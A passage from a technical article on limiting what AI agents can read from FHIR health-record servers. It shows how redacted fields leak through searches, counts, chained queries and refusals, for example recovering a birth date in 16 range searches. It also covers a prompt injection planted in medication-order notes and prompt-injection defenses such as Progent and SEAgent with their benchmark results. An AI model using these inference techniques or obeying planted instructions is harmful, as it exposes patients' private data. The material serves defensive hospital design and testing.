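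Products also differ in how they implement compartments. Fire Arrow Server supports all the links that R4 uses to define a compartment, while Fire Arrow Core supports one per resource type. In Aidbox, Health Samurai's FHIR server, the operator has to load the compartment definitions before using them. FHIR gives a server no way to describe how it has implemented its compartments, so a hospital can find out only by testing. Its test patients should include one with an implant, one in a group, one with a duplicate registration, and a mother who reported her son's allergy.

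## Query constraints: blocked parameters, permitted parameters and limits

A validator limits which patients an agent can see, but a hospital may also want to hide part of those patients' records. Suppose it runs a clinical study with 1,000 participants and uses an agent to look for side effects. The agent needs laboratory results and medication orders, but not names or birth dates. The hospital therefore uses field redaction (Fire Arrow's property filters) to remove or replace the names and birth dates.

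Redaction changes what the server returns but not what it searches. Fire Arrow warns that redacted data "remains fully indexed and searchable", so a client can work out a hidden value by searching for it. According to Fire Arrow's release notes, its server had no setting to prevent this before version 1.8.0.

### Three searches that reveal a removed value

Suppose the server removes each participant's surname and the pointer to their general practitioner. The study agent can still send these searches:

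```
GET /Patient?family=Smith
GET /Patient?_sort=family
GET /Patient?_id=123&_include=Patient:general-practitioner
```

A search for the surname "Smith" returns every participant whose surname begins with "Smith". Redaction removes the names from the response, but the resources keep their identifiers, so if Patient/123 is among them, the agent can infer that this patient's surname begins with "Smith". Replacing the names with random ones doesn't help, because the match itself reveals this. An agent might run such a search without trying to get around the redaction. If a researcher asks whether Mrs. Smith has had side effects, searching for her name is the obvious first step.

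The second search lists the participants in alphabetical order of their hidden surnames. Someone in 12th place out of 1,000 probably has a surname that starts with A. If the agent already knows a few participants' names, it can place the others between them.

The third returns patient 123 without the pointer to his doctor but adds the doctor's resource to the Bundle. Only one patient matched, so that doctor must be his.

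A response can reveal information even when it contains no records. Adding `_summary=count` to a search returns only the number of matches, which leaves no field to redact. Health Intersections' *Security Appliances and FHIR Servers* (2019) uses such a query to show the limits of security software that sits in front of a FHIR server and filters its responses. In its example, a patient has one ordinary admission and one psychiatric admission, and the user may not see mental health admissions. The software can delete the psychiatric admission from a list, but if the user asks how many inpatient admissions there are, it receives only a number and can't determine which admissions the server counted.

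A server that applies its rules before counting avoids that problem, but it can still reveal a hidden birth date by counting the permitted patients born before 1977.

### Finding a birth date in 16 searches

The study agent can find patient 123's exact birth date with yes-or-no questions. Suppose he was born between 1927 and 2026, a range of 36,525 days. Each search asks whether he was born before the middle of the remaining range:

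| Search | Result | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| `GET /Patient?_id=123&birthdate=lt1977-01-01` | No match | 1977 to 2026 (18,262 days) |
| `GET /Patient?_id=123&birthdate=lt2002-01-01` | Match | 1977 to 2001 (9,131 days) |
| `GET /Patient?_id=123&birthdate=lt1989-07-01` | Match | January 1977 to June 1989 (4,564 days) |

The prefix `lt` means "less than". At most 13 more searches leave a single day. In general, if there are N possible values:

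```
searches needed = log2(N), rounded up
log2(36,525) ≈ 15.2, so at most 16 searches
```

A hospital could not recognize this sequence by its length, because Claude Opus 4.7 averaged the same number of tool calls per task in PhysicianBench. Finding the year of birth alone takes at most seven searches.

An agent can find every participant's year of birth with 100 searches instead of 7,000 by leaving out `_id` and searching once for each year, as in `GET /Patient?birthdate=1978`. Each response lists everyone born in that year.

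Surnames take longer to identify. FHIR matches text from the start of a name and accepts several comma-separated alternatives, so one search can test half the alphabet for the next letter. Each letter takes up to five searches, and a plain eight-letter surname takes at most 45, including five to confirm that it has ended.

### Fire Arrow's blocked parameters

Fire Arrow's remedy is a list of search parameters that make the server reject the whole query. An administrator adds the list to the rule that permits the search:

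```yaml
- client-role: Practitioner
  resource: Patient
  operation: search
  validator: LegitimateInterest
  property-filters:
    - {property: "birthDate", filter: NullFilter}
  blocked-search-params: ["birthdate"]
```

`NullFilter` removes the birth date from the response. If the agent searches by `birthdate`, the server returns "403 Forbidden" and a message that names the parameter but doesn't explain why the server blocks it. A separate list, `blocked-includes`, covers requests for linked resources.

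The administrator has to write both lists by hand. One field can correspond to several parameters (a name, for example, to `name`, `family`, `given` and `phonetic`), and one parameter can test several fields. Fire Arrow does not derive the list automatically because a wrong derivation would give administrators a false sense of security.

Some search features are too complex to check this way. In `_has:Patient:link:name=Smith`, for example, the blocked word `name` sits inside a longer expression. If a rule has a list of blocked parameters, the server therefore refuses every search under that rule that uses `_has`, `_filter`, `_text` or `_content`, even if the search doesn't involve a hidden field. It also refuses all queries on that resource type in HFQL, its SQL-like language. For sorting, the server checks each sort key separately and rejects the request if any key is on the list.

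These refusals are a good example of failing closed, but they also block legitimate queries. The study agent might reasonably use `_has` to find participants who have had a certain laboratory test, but it would have to search the test results instead and collect the patients from them. Health Intersections points out that software that can't enforce its policy on complex queries ends up prohibiting features that clients commonly need.

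Blocked lists may also affect people outside the study. According to Fire Arrow, the server rejects parameters that "the matched rules" block. Read literally, this wording means that one matching rule with a blocked list is enough to reject a search, even if another rule would allow it. A general practitioner who also works on the study could then be unable to look up her own patients by name, unless she had separate accounts for the two roles.

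### What the sample list leaves out

HL7's *Resource Patient* defines 23 search parameters for patients in FHIR R4, besides the general ones that apply to every resource type. Fire Arrow's *Automatic Anonymization of Data*, a guide to setting up a clinical study, blocks 14 of them. Of the remaining nine, eight apply to fields that the guide's sample leaves visible, such as gender. The ninth, `address-use`, applies to the address, which the sample removes.

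A search for `address-use=temp` therefore returns the participants who have a temporary address. This reveals little, perhaps only that someone has recently moved. But 15 parameters test the fields that the sample hides, and its list of blocked parameters omits one of them, so an administrator who copies the list will leave that parameter unblocked. Fire Arrow's longer paper on the same subject has the same gap.

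The sample's redaction has a more serious gap, which an agent can exploit without searching. A Patient resource can include a `contact`, such as a spouse or guardian, with that person's name, phone number and address. It can also include a `text` field that summarizes the resource for human readers. The sample rules remove neither field from Patient resources, although the guide recommends removing `text` from any resource. If the hospital fills in these fields, anyone who reads the "anonymized" resource may see the contact's name and perhaps the patient's.

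#### Searches that start from another resource type

FHIR also allows chained searches, which test a field in a resource that the results point to:

```
GET /Observation?subject=Patient/123&subject:Patient.birthdate=lt1977-01-01
```

A search for patient 123's observations can include the condition that he was born before 1977. It returns his observations if he was, and nothing otherwise. Sixteen such searches with different cutoff dates reveal his birth date without any search of the Patient resource.

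In the sample, the study role can search five other types: Observation, Condition, MedicationRequest, Encounter and DiagnosticReport. None of the rules for these types has a blocked list. Fire Arrow's documentation lists chained searches as a risk but does not explain how the server checks them. If the server checks only the parameters that the matched rules block, a chained search of Observations would succeed because the Observation rule blocks nothing. The outright refusal of `_filter` also depends on a blocked list, so the study agent might be able to search Observations with `_filter=subject.name co "Johnson"` ("co" means "contains"). This is an inference from the documentation, and nobody has demonstrated the flaw, but a hospital should test for it.

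Listing every chained name would be impractical. The five types each have two parameters that point to the patient, `subject` and `patient`, so the 14 blocked parameters become 5 × 2 × 14 = 140 chained ones. Chains can also be longer, as in `DiagnosticReport?result.patient.name=Johnson`, which goes from a report to a test result and then to the patient. HL7 sets no limit on the length of a chain, so turning chaining off for the study agent is safer than extending the list. Servers can do this because HL7 makes support for chaining optional.

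HL7's *FHIR Security* advises servers to consider whether the client may access the chained resource as well as the one it searches. Following that advice would not catch this case because the study agent has permission to search Patient resources, just not by birth date.

### A blocklist is a permissive default, one level down

Let P be the set of parameters in a query, B a list of blocked parameters and A a list of permitted ones. The two kinds of list work as follows:

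```
blocked list      accept the query if no member of P is in B
permitted list    accept the query if every member of P is in A
```

With a blocked list, the server accepts any parameter that isn't on the list. The sample configuration for the study sets the default validator to `Forbidden`, so the server denies a search by default unless a rule permits the role to search that resource type. But once it permits a search of Patient, it allows parameters by default, so it accepts `address-use`, which isn't on the blocked list.

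Blocked lists go out of date for the same reason that prohibitions on resource types do. If a hospital defines its own search parameter called `birth-year` for a screening program, the study agent can use it, because the list blocks only `birthdate`. Fire Arrow's *FHIR anonymization* warns that the list has to cover every parameter that could reveal a redacted field, including parameters added later. Version 2.3.0 of an older Fire Arrow product let clients send custom parameters, which it added to the query "as-is".

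A permitted list has to reject unlisted parameters, not ignore them. HL7 recommends that servers generally ignore parameters they don't recognize, partly because other software on the network may add some. That can be dangerous when a parameter is there to narrow a search. Suppose the medication-summary agent misspells a word:

```
GET /MedicationRequest?patient=123&staus=active
```

A lenient server drops the misspelled condition and returns all of patient 123's orders, including those for drugs he stopped years ago. The agent might then list those drugs as current.

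A client can ask for strict handling, in which the server returns an error for an unknown parameter, but HL7 doesn't require servers to comply. The open-source server from LinuxForHealth is strict by default, and its administrators decide whether clients may change this. FHIR also requires a server to report which parameters it used, so the software around the agent can compare them with the ones in the request.

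### Stricter designs

#### A list of permitted parameters

For the medication-summary agent, a permitted list could be short:

```
Patient               _id
MedicationRequest     patient, status
AllergyIntolerance    patient
Observation           patient, category, code, date, _sort, _count
```

A hospital can limit the permitted parameters to those that test only fields the agent may see. The summary agent could then search by `status`, which it can already read in the orders themselves, but the study agent couldn't search by `birthdate`, because the results would reveal information that the server had removed.

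Bubble, a platform for building web apps without writing code, applies a similar principle by default. *Search Privacy & Constraints* (Maconi, 2026) describes a July 2026 update that separated permission to view a field from permission to search on it. If a developer never sets the search permission, it follows the view permission. Bubble can do this automatically because its search conditions refer directly to fields, whereas FHIR's parameters don't correspond to fields one to one.

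New apps on Bubble use a strict mode that checks every search condition against the permissions. Existing apps got an "automatic" mode, which also allows any condition that matches a search on one of the app's own pages. The reasoning is that legitimate searches come from the app's pages and an attacker's do not. This works for conventional apps, but an agent's legitimate searches don't come from a page either. Requests made through Bubble's data interface also have no page, so automatic mode checks them against the permissions alone.

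Other products restrict the form of a search. PingDirectory is a directory server, a database that companies use to store user accounts. According to Ping Identity's *Restricting the type of search filter used by clients*, an administrator can list the types of filter a client may use and leave out range searches, which make the 16-step method possible. The main purpose is to avoid queries that use a lot of server resources.

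LinuxForHealth's server supports all search parameters by default, but its operator can choose which ones to support. The choice applies to the whole server, so removing `birthdate` would prevent both the study agent and the staff who register patients from searching by it. Fire Arrow's rules have no setting for permitted parameters. A hospital can approximate one by blocking all 23 Patient parameters and leaving only the general parameter `_id`, but any custom parameter it adds later will be permitted by default.

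#### Reads without searches

Fire Arrow prefers to let clients with redacted access read resources but not search them. A read contains no search conditions, so the client can't use it to test guesses about the redacted data.

Reading records by address isn't enough for the medication-summary agent. The agent has the address of Patient/123 but not the addresses of his orders, allergies or laboratory results, and the patient's record doesn't link to them. Reading that record would give the agent his name and age but not his medications. GraphQL reads have the same limitation when they only follow links from the record being read.

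The hospital's own software could run the searches and give the agent a list of record addresses, much as LLMonFHIR gives its model a list of entries to pick from. The agent could then choose which records to open but not which searches to run. If the software left an allergy off the list, the agent would have no way to find it and include it in its summary.

#### Fixed queries

The hospital can also write the searches in advance and let the agent fill in the values. Elekta, which makes radiotherapy equipment and software for cancer clinics, documents its FHIR interface in roughly this way. The documentation has a separate entry for each search, such as allergies by patient and category or allergies by patient and clinical status, and every entry requires a patient.

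FHIR has a standard feature for this, the named query:

```
GET /MedicationRequest?_query=current-drugs&patient=123
```

Here `current-drugs` is a query the hospital has defined. HL7 requires a server to refuse a named query it doesn't recognize, but recommends ignoring unknown parameters. Deny-by-default therefore applies to named queries but not to ordinary searches.

A fixed query can still return too much data if the client can set some of its parameters. For example, Elekta's allergy search accepts an optional `_revinclude` parameter, which adds other resources that refer to the results. If the interface accepts any value for this parameter, the client can use an allergy search to request much more than allergies.

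Fixed queries also prevent the agent from following up an unexpected finding unless somebody has written a query for it, and they may affect its accuracy. The loss is small for a medication summary, which needs the same four types of data every time, but would be much larger for an agent that investigates unexplained fatigue.

### Limits on the values in a query

Some agents need to search a field they shouldn't see. For example, an agent that answers a hospital's phones might check a caller's birth date without seeing everyone's. Bubble still supports hidden but searchable fields, though its security scan flags them if the developer has marked the data as sensitive.

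In such cases, the server can limit which values it accepts. The effect on the search for a birth date is large:

| What the server accepts for `birthdate` | Searches needed for one patient, at most |
|---|---|
| Ranges, such as "before 1977" | 16 |
| Several values separated by commas | 16 |
| One year, month or day at a time | 140 |
| One complete date at a time | About 36,500 |

Blocking range searches doesn't stop an agent from guessing a date of birth if the server accepts lists. The agent can test half of the 100 years at once, then half the months, then half the days, which takes at most 7 + 4 + 5 = 16 searches. If the server accepts only single values, the agent can still find the year, then the month, then the day, in at most 99 + 11 + 30 = 140 searches. Guessing is slow only if the server requires one complete date. If the phone agent also has to stop after five attempts, a random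 guesser has about a 1 in 7,300 chance of success, and someone who knows the caller's year of birth has about a 1 in 73 chance.

PingDirectory has a comparable limit for text. An administrator can set a minimum number of characters so that a client can't search for every name starting with "a", then "b", and so on, which Ping Identity calls "trawling". Raising the minimum from one letter to five increases the number of possible combinations from 26 to 26^5, or about 11.9 million. Real names use far fewer combinations, so a client with a list of common surnames would need many fewer searches.

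#### A required patient

Several health record systems reject searches that are too broad. Oracle's *Get metadata* shows that a search for billing accounts must specify the account, the patient or the guarantor. Orion Health requires patient searches to include a minimum combination of details. According to HL7, services that match patients across databases often return nothing if the client supplies too little information, such as only part of a surname.

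Requiring every search to name a patient would block the search for every hemoglobin result on the server. An agent that forgot to name a patient would get an error and could correct its search. But the requirement would not stop the study agent from finding patient 123's birth date, because its searches for that date already name him.

The server also has to check that the client may see the patient or organization it names in a query. Before version 2.5.2, a bug in a Fire Arrow product let practitioners search for and retrieve an organization's patients without having a role there. An advisory listed by Vulners, a database of security flaws, describes a fault in an authorization component for a FHIR server on Amazon's cloud. Searches could return more data than the client's token permitted, though only about people whose data the client could already access.

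#### A date window

A hospital might restrict the summary agent to laboratory results from the past 12 months. This keeps the response short and limits what a misdirected agent can collect, but it can also exclude important results. If patient 123's last kidney function test was 14 months ago, the agent won't find it. The agent's instructions should therefore state the 12-month limit, so that the agent writes "none in the past year" rather than "never tested".

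Allergy searches should have no date limit, because a severe reaction to penicillin in 1998 still matters. Even a filter that seems harmless can hide an allergy. In HL7's example, a search for allergies with the status "active" leaves out every allergy that has no recorded status, which HL7 calls "probably unsafe". A second search, with `clinical-status:missing=true`, finds those. A fixed query for allergies should either run both searches or omit the status filter.

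### Limits on volume

A server can cap the number of results on each page. FHIR lets the client request a page size with `_count`, and the server may return fewer. But the client can follow the link to the next page until it has everything, so with a cap of 50 it can still retrieve 1,000 results in 20 requests. To limit the total, the server also has to limit the number of pages or requests.

Limiting the page size doesn't limit how many linked resources a search returns, because `_count` applies only to the main results. HL7 warns that a search that repeatedly follows every kind of link may retrieve a patient's full record "or even more than that". A hospital that limits page sizes should therefore also limit the include parameters that request linked resources.

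Rate limits offer only modest protection. At 60 requests a minute, the study agent can find one participant's birth date in 16 seconds and everyone's year of birth in 100 seconds. A much lower limit would interfere with ordinary work because some agents make dozens of tool calls per task.

A rate limit is more useful when the server also limits the values a search can use. If each search must specify one participant and one complete date, trying every date for one participant at 60 requests a minute takes about ten hours, and doing this for all 1,000 participants takes more than a year. The server has to count requests per account because a hospital may run many copies of an agent at once.

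Staff would also have plenty of time to notice such a pattern in the server's log. The log needs protection too, because it may contain the names and dates in each search. HL7 advises that logs of web addresses be considered as sensitive as the records themselves.

### When a refusal gives the answer

Refusing a request can reveal the information that the refusal was supposed to protect. Suppose the summary agent may see only patient 123, and the server checks permissions after it runs a search, without narrowing the search first. The agent asks about patient 456:

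```
GET /Patient?_id=456&birthdate=lt1977-01-01
```

| Patient 456's birth date | What the server finds | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1977 | One patient, whom the agent may not see | 403 Forbidden |
| 1977 or later | Nothing | An empty Bundle |

An error means the patient's record matches the search, and an empty Bundle means it doesn't. With at most 16 searches, the agent can find the birth date of a patient whose record it can't open. It could also search patient 456's conditions for the HIV code, and an error would confirm the diagnosis.

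A server avoids this if hidden data never affects its answers. Let D and D′ be two versions of the database that differ only in data the client may not see. A query q reveals nothing about that data if

```
answer(q, D) = answer(q, D′)
```

Narrowing the search before running it meets this condition, because the server looks only at patient 123 and returns an empty Bundle in both cases. Rejecting a blocked parameter also meets it, because the server refuses any search by `birthdate`, whatever the database contains.

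A hospital can decide which refusals should be visible by checking whether they depend on hidden data. If a refusal depends only on the request and the rules, an error reveals nothing about any patient. If it depends on hidden data, the server should respond as though the data didn't exist. Fire Arrow Server returns an empty list when a search rule is missing, but it could safely return an error because that refusal is the same for every patient. Since version 1.8.0, it has also returned empty results for some HFQL queries that it used to reject, which makes a missing permission harder to notice there too.

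HL7's advice on refusing requests focuses on hiding whether data exists. According to HL7, a client that receives an empty Bundle can't tell whether access was refused or there was no data, and "404 Not Found" works similarly for a single resource. HL7 reserves 403 for clients known well enough to be told that they lack permission. A server can't completely hide whether a resource exists if it lets clients choose the address of a resource they create, because a client can try to write to `/Observation/987` and learn from the response whether something is already there.

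Developers have also raised the concern that a server's response can hint at a sensitive diagnosis even when the server withholds the data. A contributor to the forum thread *Data Leakage and US Core Error Guidance* objected to returning "401 Unauthorized" because it reveals to the client that the resource exists, and gave an HIV lab result as an example. Jafari (2021) adds in *Search* that even a notice that the server has removed something can suggest that the record includes a sensitive condition. Jafari's software deletes the total number of matches from the response.

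This secrecy can be dangerous in a medication summary because some HIV drugs interact badly with common medicines, including certain cholesterol drugs. If the server silently hides patient 123's HIV treatment, the agent's list looks complete and a clinician may prescribe one of those medicines. A notice that something is missing could prevent this but might also disclose the diagnosis. The hospital could send the notice to a pharmacist who has permission to see the full record.

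Response times could leak information in the same way. In *Policy based Authentication and Authorization*, Dexter (2020), a developer new to FHIR, raised the concern without measuring the effect. A server might refuse some requests at once and spend seconds on others, which could reveal whether a patient has a condition. An agent could repeat the same query many times to average out random delays, which is one reason to limit request rates. Refusing a request before the server looks at any data removes differences in both timing and content.

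#### Testing with true and false guesses

A hospital can test for these leaks by sending each forbidden search twice, once with a correct guess and once with a wrong one. The two responses should be identical. For a test participant named Johnson, born in 1978, the searches might include:

| Search with a correct guess | Mistake it could expose |
|---|---|
| `GET /Patient?family:exact=Johnson` | The list blocks `family` but not `family:exact` |
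| `POST /Patient/_search`, with `family=Johnson` in the body | The server checks only the web address |
| `GET /Observation?patient.family=Johnson` | The blocked list applies only to searches of Patient |
| `GET /Patient?birthdate=1978&_summary=count` | The server hides the patients but counts them |

Another test, which requires no guessing, checks whether the Patient resources that `GET /Observation?_include=Observation:patient` adds to the results have the same fields removed as in a direct read.

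## Whose permissions an agent carries and where they are checked

Every rule, validator and list of blocked parameters applies to a particular identity, so a hospital has to decide whose identity its agent uses. It can give the agent a key that many users share, the permissions of the clinician who asks for the summary, or a narrower role of its own.

A shared key is the quickest option to set up. A developer puts one set of credentials in a configuration file, and every request uses it, no matter who makes the request. Because the key has to work for everyone, it tends to have access to anything anyone might need. Fire Arrow's *LLM Access Control for Healthcare* concedes that using one key for all calls is technically possible, but the log then no longer links each request to a person.

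The software around the agent can pass on the user's permissions by attaching the clinician's own token to each FHIR request. The model never holds the token. Fire Arrow's *Privacy-Preserving, Certifiable AI Agents on FHIR* recommends this whenever the agent is answering a logged-in user. The hospital needs no new rules, because the agent can read exactly what the clinician can read. The drawback is that on a server that uses the `LegitimateInterest` validator, a clinician may be able to open all 50,000 charts, which gives the same access to an agent that needs only one.

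An agent with a separate role logs in as itself, as it does under the eight rules for the medication summary. Fire Arrow recommends this for background work, such as overnight summaries, when there is no user whose token the agent could carry.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Hardy introduced the term in *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article about a Fortran compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to any file in its own directory, because it kept usage statistics there, and that directory also held the company's billing file. When a user named the billing file for the output, the compiler overwrote it, even though the user had no right to change it, because the compiler had no way to separate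 its own authority from the user's.

An agent is easier to confuse than a compiler because any text it reads can work as an instruction. Suppose someone has planted a sentence in the notes on one of patient 123's medication orders, telling the agent to add patient 456's laboratory results to the summary. Suppose also that a receptionist, who may not see laboratory results, asks the agent for patient 123's. The three arrangements handle these requests differently:

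| Arrangement | Planted request for patient 456 | Receptionist's request for patient 123 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared key with wide access | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| User's own permissions | Succeeds if the clinician may open 456's chart | Refused |
| Separate role, limited to patient 123 | Refused | Succeeds, unless something else checks the receptionist |

The receptionist's case is closest to Hardy's, since a person with little authority uses the program's greater authority. Giving the agent a narrow role limits what she can access through it, but she can still exceed her own permissions. Running the agent with the user's permissions prevents this, but when the user is a clinician, the agent can still misuse everything the clinician can access.

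Fire Arrow argues that if the agent carries the user's token, the worst result of a planted instruction is "a confused query, not an unauthorized read." The read is authorized only in the sense that the clinician could have opened patient 456's chart herself. She didn't ask for that patient's results, and if the agent can also send messages, it may send them to someone who has no right to see them.

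The remedy is to require both permissions. Let U be what the user may access and A what the agent's role may access. The agent should then get only what is in both:

```
U ∩ A
```

In Fire Arrow's *MCP for FHIR*, the agent logs in as itself and also carries the user's identity, but the access rules depend only on the user's identity. The system logs the agent's identity but doesn't use it to narrow the agent's access.

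### SMART scopes

FHIR already has a common way to combine a user's permissions with a narrower set for an app. HL7's *SMART App Launch* defines scopes, short strings that an app sends to request particular kinds of access. The medication-summary agent could request these:

```
launch
patient/Patient.rs
patient/MedicationRequest.rs
patient/AllergyIntolerance.rs
patient/Observation.rs?category=http://terminology.hl7.org/CodeSystem/observation-category|laboratory
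```

Before the slash, `patient` means one patient's data, `user` means whatever the current user can access, and `system` is for programs that run without a user. The letters after the resource type stand for create, read, update, delete and search, so `rs` allows reading and searching. The last line also uses a search parameter to limit observations to laboratory results.

The scopes don't name the patient, so when the clinician opens the agent from patient 123's chart, the record system returns `"patient": "123"` with the token and limits the `patient` scopes to that patient's data. HL7 specifies that scopes never add to the permissions a user already has. The agent therefore gets only data that belongs to patient 123, that the scopes cover and that the clinician may see, so both the planted request and the receptionist's request should fail.

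Scopes are coarse in several ways:

- Like HAPI's `allResources()`, `patient/*.rs` also covers types that the server adds later.
- `patient/Observation.c` lets an app that records blood pressure add any other kind of observation too.
- A limit by category also lets through records that have other categories as well, as HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* points out. If a sensitive observation has both a laboratory label and another one, the agent gets it.

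The scope language cannot hide a field, block a search parameter or cap the number of requests. HL7 regards limits that use chained searches or `_filter` as experimental. Neither SMART nor FHIR provides a way to describe the user's underlying permissions, so each product defines them in its own rules.

The record system may grant different scopes from those the app requested. If it leaves out `patient/AllergyIntolerance.rs`, the agent can't search for allergies, so the software around the agent should compare the requested and granted scopes and stop before it produces a summary with a blank allergy section. This check won't catch every gap, because a server can grant the scope, answer a search with "200 OK" and still omit results that the user isn't allowed to see.

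An app can also request `offline_access`, which lets it keep renewing its token after the user has gone offline. An agent that takes a minute to write a summary doesn't need this, and without it a misdirected agent has less time to do harm.

### A hospital that relies on the record system's tokens

Yuksel describes an assistant at the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels that uses SMART in this way. When a clinician opens the assistant, Epic issues a token that limits the data it can access according to the clinician's role, the selected patient and the app's permissions. Epic's log of who accessed what also covers the assistant. The hospital runs the model, Qwen3-235B, on its own server, and no patient data leaves its network.

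The hospital's software, not the model, writes the FHIR queries. It always fetches the patient's demographics, allergies, chronic conditions, medications and immunizations, then adds up to 20 documents, stopping at 50,000 characters. The model composes its own searches only for medical literature, so a planted instruction has little influence over which patient data the software requests. The deployment shows that a busy hospital can run an assistant on the record system's own tokens, but it is weaker evidence about agents that choose their own queries.

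Yuksel measured how much clinicians used the assistant, but not whether it returned data it shouldn't have. The pilot does show that users rarely report problems, since the 28 physicians rated only 47 of 815 responses (5.8%). They reported omissions more often than any other specific fault, and the hospital traced one omission to pathology results that its FHIR system had not indexed correctly.

### What the access log has to record

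A log that names only the agent can't show whom it was working for, and a log that names only the clinician can't show that a program did the reading. Passing on the clinician's token unchanged causes the latter problem. If the agent reads 50 laboratory results in two seconds, the server's log shows that the clinician read them. Fire Arrow presents this as an advantage over a generic AI account, but its paper on MCP calls for both identities. A complete entry for the medication summary might look like this:

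| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent | Medication-summary agent |
| Acting for | The clinician who asked |
| Tool call | `get_current_medications` |
| FHIR request | `GET /MedicationRequest?patient=123&status=active` |
| Rule that decided | Rule 4 |
| Outcome | Granted, seven orders returned |
| Shared identifier | Links this request to the others from the same tool call |

The shared identifier links the several FHIR requests that one tool call can produce, and the recorded outcome shows refusals that the agent may not mention. To reconstruct what the agent did with the data, the hospital also needs the agent's own log of prompts and answers.

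Patients can have a right to know who opened their records. If an agent opens them for a clinician and the log lists only the clinician, a patient may see the clinician's name beside dozens of entries the clinician never looked at. Fire Arrow suggests showing both the product's name and the person it acted for.

FHIR offers limited help with this. Health Samurai's *ai agent guardrails for fhir* argues that the standard has no vocabulary for a reader that is a model rather than a person. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026) introduces an AI transparency guide that HL7 is working on. The guide uses labels and provenance entries to mark AI's part in creating data, but an agent that only reads data creates nothing to label.

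More general standards for agents are also unfinished. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) listed delegated authority among the long-term questions. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft with contributors from Amazon, OpenAI and Okta, proposes applying existing standards such as OAuth instead of inventing new ones. In June the OpenID Foundation (2026) adopted working drafts on authorizing MCP tools and on handling requests that need approval first. For health data, the draft *SMART Permission Tickets* describes a signed grant that works only for one named client, so another program that copied it couldn't use it.

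### Checks in the tool layer and the data layer

The tool layer, where the agent calls its tools, and the data layer, the FHIR server itself, each have information that the other lacks:

| Question | Tool layer | Data layer |
|---|---|---|
| What task is the agent doing? | Can know | Usually can't |
| Whose result is Observation/987? | Can't tell without fetching it | Can look it up |
| Does the check cover every route to the records? | Only requests that pass through it | Every request to the server |
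| Can it stop an email that contains the results? | Yes, if email is one of the tools | No |

Fire Arrow, which sells FHIR servers, wants the data layer to make all authorization decisions and the MCP server only to translate tool calls into FHIR requests. Its strongest argument is that a planted instruction can change what the agent requests but can't change the data layer's rules. Fire Arrow still recommends narrow tools, such as `lookup_recent_observations(patient_id)` instead of a general `fhir_search`, because they are harder to misuse. It also adds human approval for risky calls.

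#### A default emptied by one permission

PolicyLayer sells a gateway that checks tool calls before they reach an MCP server. PolicyLayer's *generalFhirSearch* recommends this policy for a tool that searches a server made by Medplum, a maker of health record software:

```json
{
  "version": "1",
  "default": "deny",
  "tools": {
    "generalFhirSearch": {}
  }
}
```

The policy denies by default and permits one tool. PolicyLayer lists 37 tools for this MCP server, so the policy blocks 36 of them. But the permitted tool can search any resource type with any parameters, so the agent barely needs the other tools to read data. The empty braces mean that the policy sets no conditions on these searches. It therefore allows the search for every hemoglobin result, as well as one that adds each patient's name and contact details.

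PolicyLayer rates the tool "Low Risk" because a search changes nothing and misuse "would only expose existing data". That reasoning doesn't suit a hospital, where the rules are mainly meant to prevent such exposure.

The page also suggests an optional limit of ten calls a minute, but a single search can return many patients' records.

The policy may do no harm if the FHIR server behind the gateway has strict rules of its own and the MCP server's credentials are narrow, but then the data layer provides the protection. A hospital that wants the gateway to protect patients has to add conditions on the tool's arguments or replace the tool with narrower ones.

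### Research on fixed permission rules for agents

Researchers have tested rules that examine a tool's arguments as well as its name. In Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, the authors describe a system that works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the user's task and writes a policy for it, such as "allow laboratory searches when the patient is 123".
2. Ordinary code checks each tool call against the policy. Prohibitions take priority, and the code blocks any call that no rule matches.
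3. As the agent learns more, a language model may propose a new policy.
4. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new policy would permit any call that the old one did not. If so, the change needs approval.

If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P permits, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

Having a solver check the model's proposed access could add the limit that the clinician's token lacks. If a planted instruction led the model to propose access to patient 456, the solver would flag the change, even though the clinician is allowed to open that patient's chart.

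Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. With agents running on GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agents completed about as many of their real tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. A simpler defense that removed whole tools without checking their arguments was less secure and less useful. PolicyLayer's rule has the same weakness.

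The 1.0% figure doesn't show how well the approval step works, because the simulated user approved every expansion. Without updates, the initial policy reduced successful attacks to 2.5%, and none succeeded when a person reviewed the policies. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so reviewing them may be practical. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies and that Progent doesn't cover attacks on the text an agent writes. For example, an agent could follow a planted instruction to leave an allergy out of the summary without making a forbidden tool call.

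#### Rules about where information has been

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses mandatory access control, in which central rules constrain every agent and tool. Its system, SEAgent, labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and how private and trustworthy its output is. SEAgent also tracks how information flows between tools and agents. One rule blocks a sensitive write if the agent has taken in untrusted outside content. Another blocks email after the agent has read highly sensitive personal data.

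No attack succeeded against SEAgent on AgentDojo or InjecAgent, two benchmarks of planted instructions. On AgentDojo, 39.1% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. In a case study, SEAgent also stopped a confused deputy attack, in which an untrusted web-browsing agent told a trusted agent to unlock a door. On ordinary tasks, SEAgent was somewhat more accurate than the unprotected agent when the task needed one tool or at least three, but less accurate when it needed two (71% compared with 79%).

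Unlike Progent, SEAgent allows any action that no rule matches. Ji and colleagues wrote their rules for the kinds of attack in the benchmarks, so a score of zero doesn't show how the system would handle an attack that no rule describes. In a hospital, the planted request for patient 456's results might be such an attack, because the rule about outside content blocks writes but not reads.

The labels would also be hard to choose. If the hospital labels patients' messages as untrusted outside content, an agent that reads a message about side effects can't then change the prescription. If it labels them as trusted, an instruction planted in a message could lead the agent to change a prescription. Ji and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem in their tests, where SEAgent twice wrongly blocked an agent that had consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment.

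#### Tests closer to health care

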